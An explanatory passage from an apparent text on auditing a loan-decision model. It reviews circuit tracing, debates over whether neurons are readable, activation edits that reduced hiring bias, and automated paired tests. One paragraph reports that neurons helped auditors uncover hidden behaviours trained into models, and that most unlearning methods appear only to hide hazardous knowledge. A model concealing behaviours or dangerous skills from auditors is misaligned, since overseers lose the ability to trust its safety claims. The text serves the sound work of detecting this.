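Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the input and the output. One of the best-known methods still has the problem of surrogates, because it also depends on a simpler stand-in.

A language model processes text in layers, many of which contain neurons, small units that each compute one number. Many researchers thought that single neurons were hard to interpret because they mixed unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the neurons, with up to ten million units that correspond to recognisable concepts more often than neurons do. They then traced how these units influence one another. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", units for the first letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated other units that made the completion "DAG"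 more likely.

When the Anthropic researchers ran an 18-layer model with the substitute in place of its neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. This isn't comparable with a surrogate tree's fidelity of 95 per cent, because the tree chooses between two answers and the substitute had a whole vocabulary to choose from. The researchers had also left out prompts on which the original model was very confident.

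To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction that cancels the substitute's errors on that prompt. The correction guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so an auditor should give the match no weight. The researchers note that the substitute and the original model may still use different mechanisms. They check this by changing some of the units and comparing the effects with the traced circuits. The effects generally agree, with some deviations.

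The result is a local explanation. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a diagram for one prompt often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections. They also tried to read the substitute's connections across all prompts, which would be closer to a global explanation, but those connections were often harder to interpret.

### Reading the neurons themselves

Research from 2026 suggests that the substitute may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace circuits through a model's own neurons. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons are readable after all. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that about 90 per cent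 of these units in one open model have one main function.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in an open Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Software agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

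If these findings hold up, an auditor with access to the model's weights does not need to check how closely a substitute matches the original. But even if each part of the model is readable, there may be too many parts to review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could review that many descriptions for each token of a loan letter, so somebody would have to summarise them and then test the summary's fidelity.

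The stronger claims are also disputed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. The same report quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings is understood by anyone. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of interpretability method can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

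### Which claims internals have supported

Work on internals has been most convincing where somebody used it to change a model's behaviour and then measured the change. Karvonen and Marks did this for the hiring bias that appeared in realistic prompts. They averaged a model's activations (its internal numbers) over texts about men and over texts about women, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations h to the midpoint along that direction:

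h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint. If men average 3 along the direction and women average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2. Together with a similar edit for race, it reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1. The edit for race also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group.

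This supports the claim that activations along these directions contributed to the bias. Paired tests provided the evidence that the bias had shrunk, and the loan model's auditor would need such tests anyway.

Internals have also helped reveal what a model has hidden. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. It also reports that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Ordinary questions might not reveal the difference, which matters when a developer claims that a model no longer has a dangerous skill.

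For the loan-letter model, internals would probably be most useful for the pregnancy claim. A direction or neuron for pregnancy might respond to "we are expecting in June" and to phrases the auditor hasn't thought of. The auditor could then search the bank's mail for letters that activate it and test those. Failing to find one would prove little, since the model could represent pregnancy in some other way. For the claim about unusual letters, internals can suggest why the model makes mistakes, but someone still has to count the mistakes. A provider that rents its model may be unable to offer this access.

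### What a global explanation adds

Somebody has to decide what to change in a paired test. Arcuschin and colleagues partly automated this step. A language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might matter, and another program wrote versions with and without each factor. McNemar's test, corrected for the number of factors, then identified those that changed decisions. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, the procedure found effects that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, including effects of writing formality and fluency in Spanish.

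The model that proposed the factors was given the applications but not the decisions, so it could suggest only what seemed plausible from the text. A surrogate tree or feature ranking uses the decisions. It is limited to listed features, but it can highlight one that nobody suspected of having much effect. An auditor could sensibly use both approaches to find candidate factors, then test them.

In the career-break example, the error rates show that the repaired model wrongly refers more creditworthy women than men, and the paired test rules out sex itself as the direct cause, but neither identifies the career break. A tree fitted to the creditworthy applicants' letters could split first on whether a letter mentions a career break, because the referral rate is 40 per cent for letters that do and 10 per cent for letters that don't. The auditor would then add a career break to letters without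 one and see whether the recommendations change.

The tree would also show the bank's credit officers how the main features combine. A list of 50 paired-test results gives the effect of each change separately, but it doesn't describe a typical letter that the model refers. A tree with three questions can describe one in half a page, and a credit officer who reads it may object to a rule that no auditor had thought to test.
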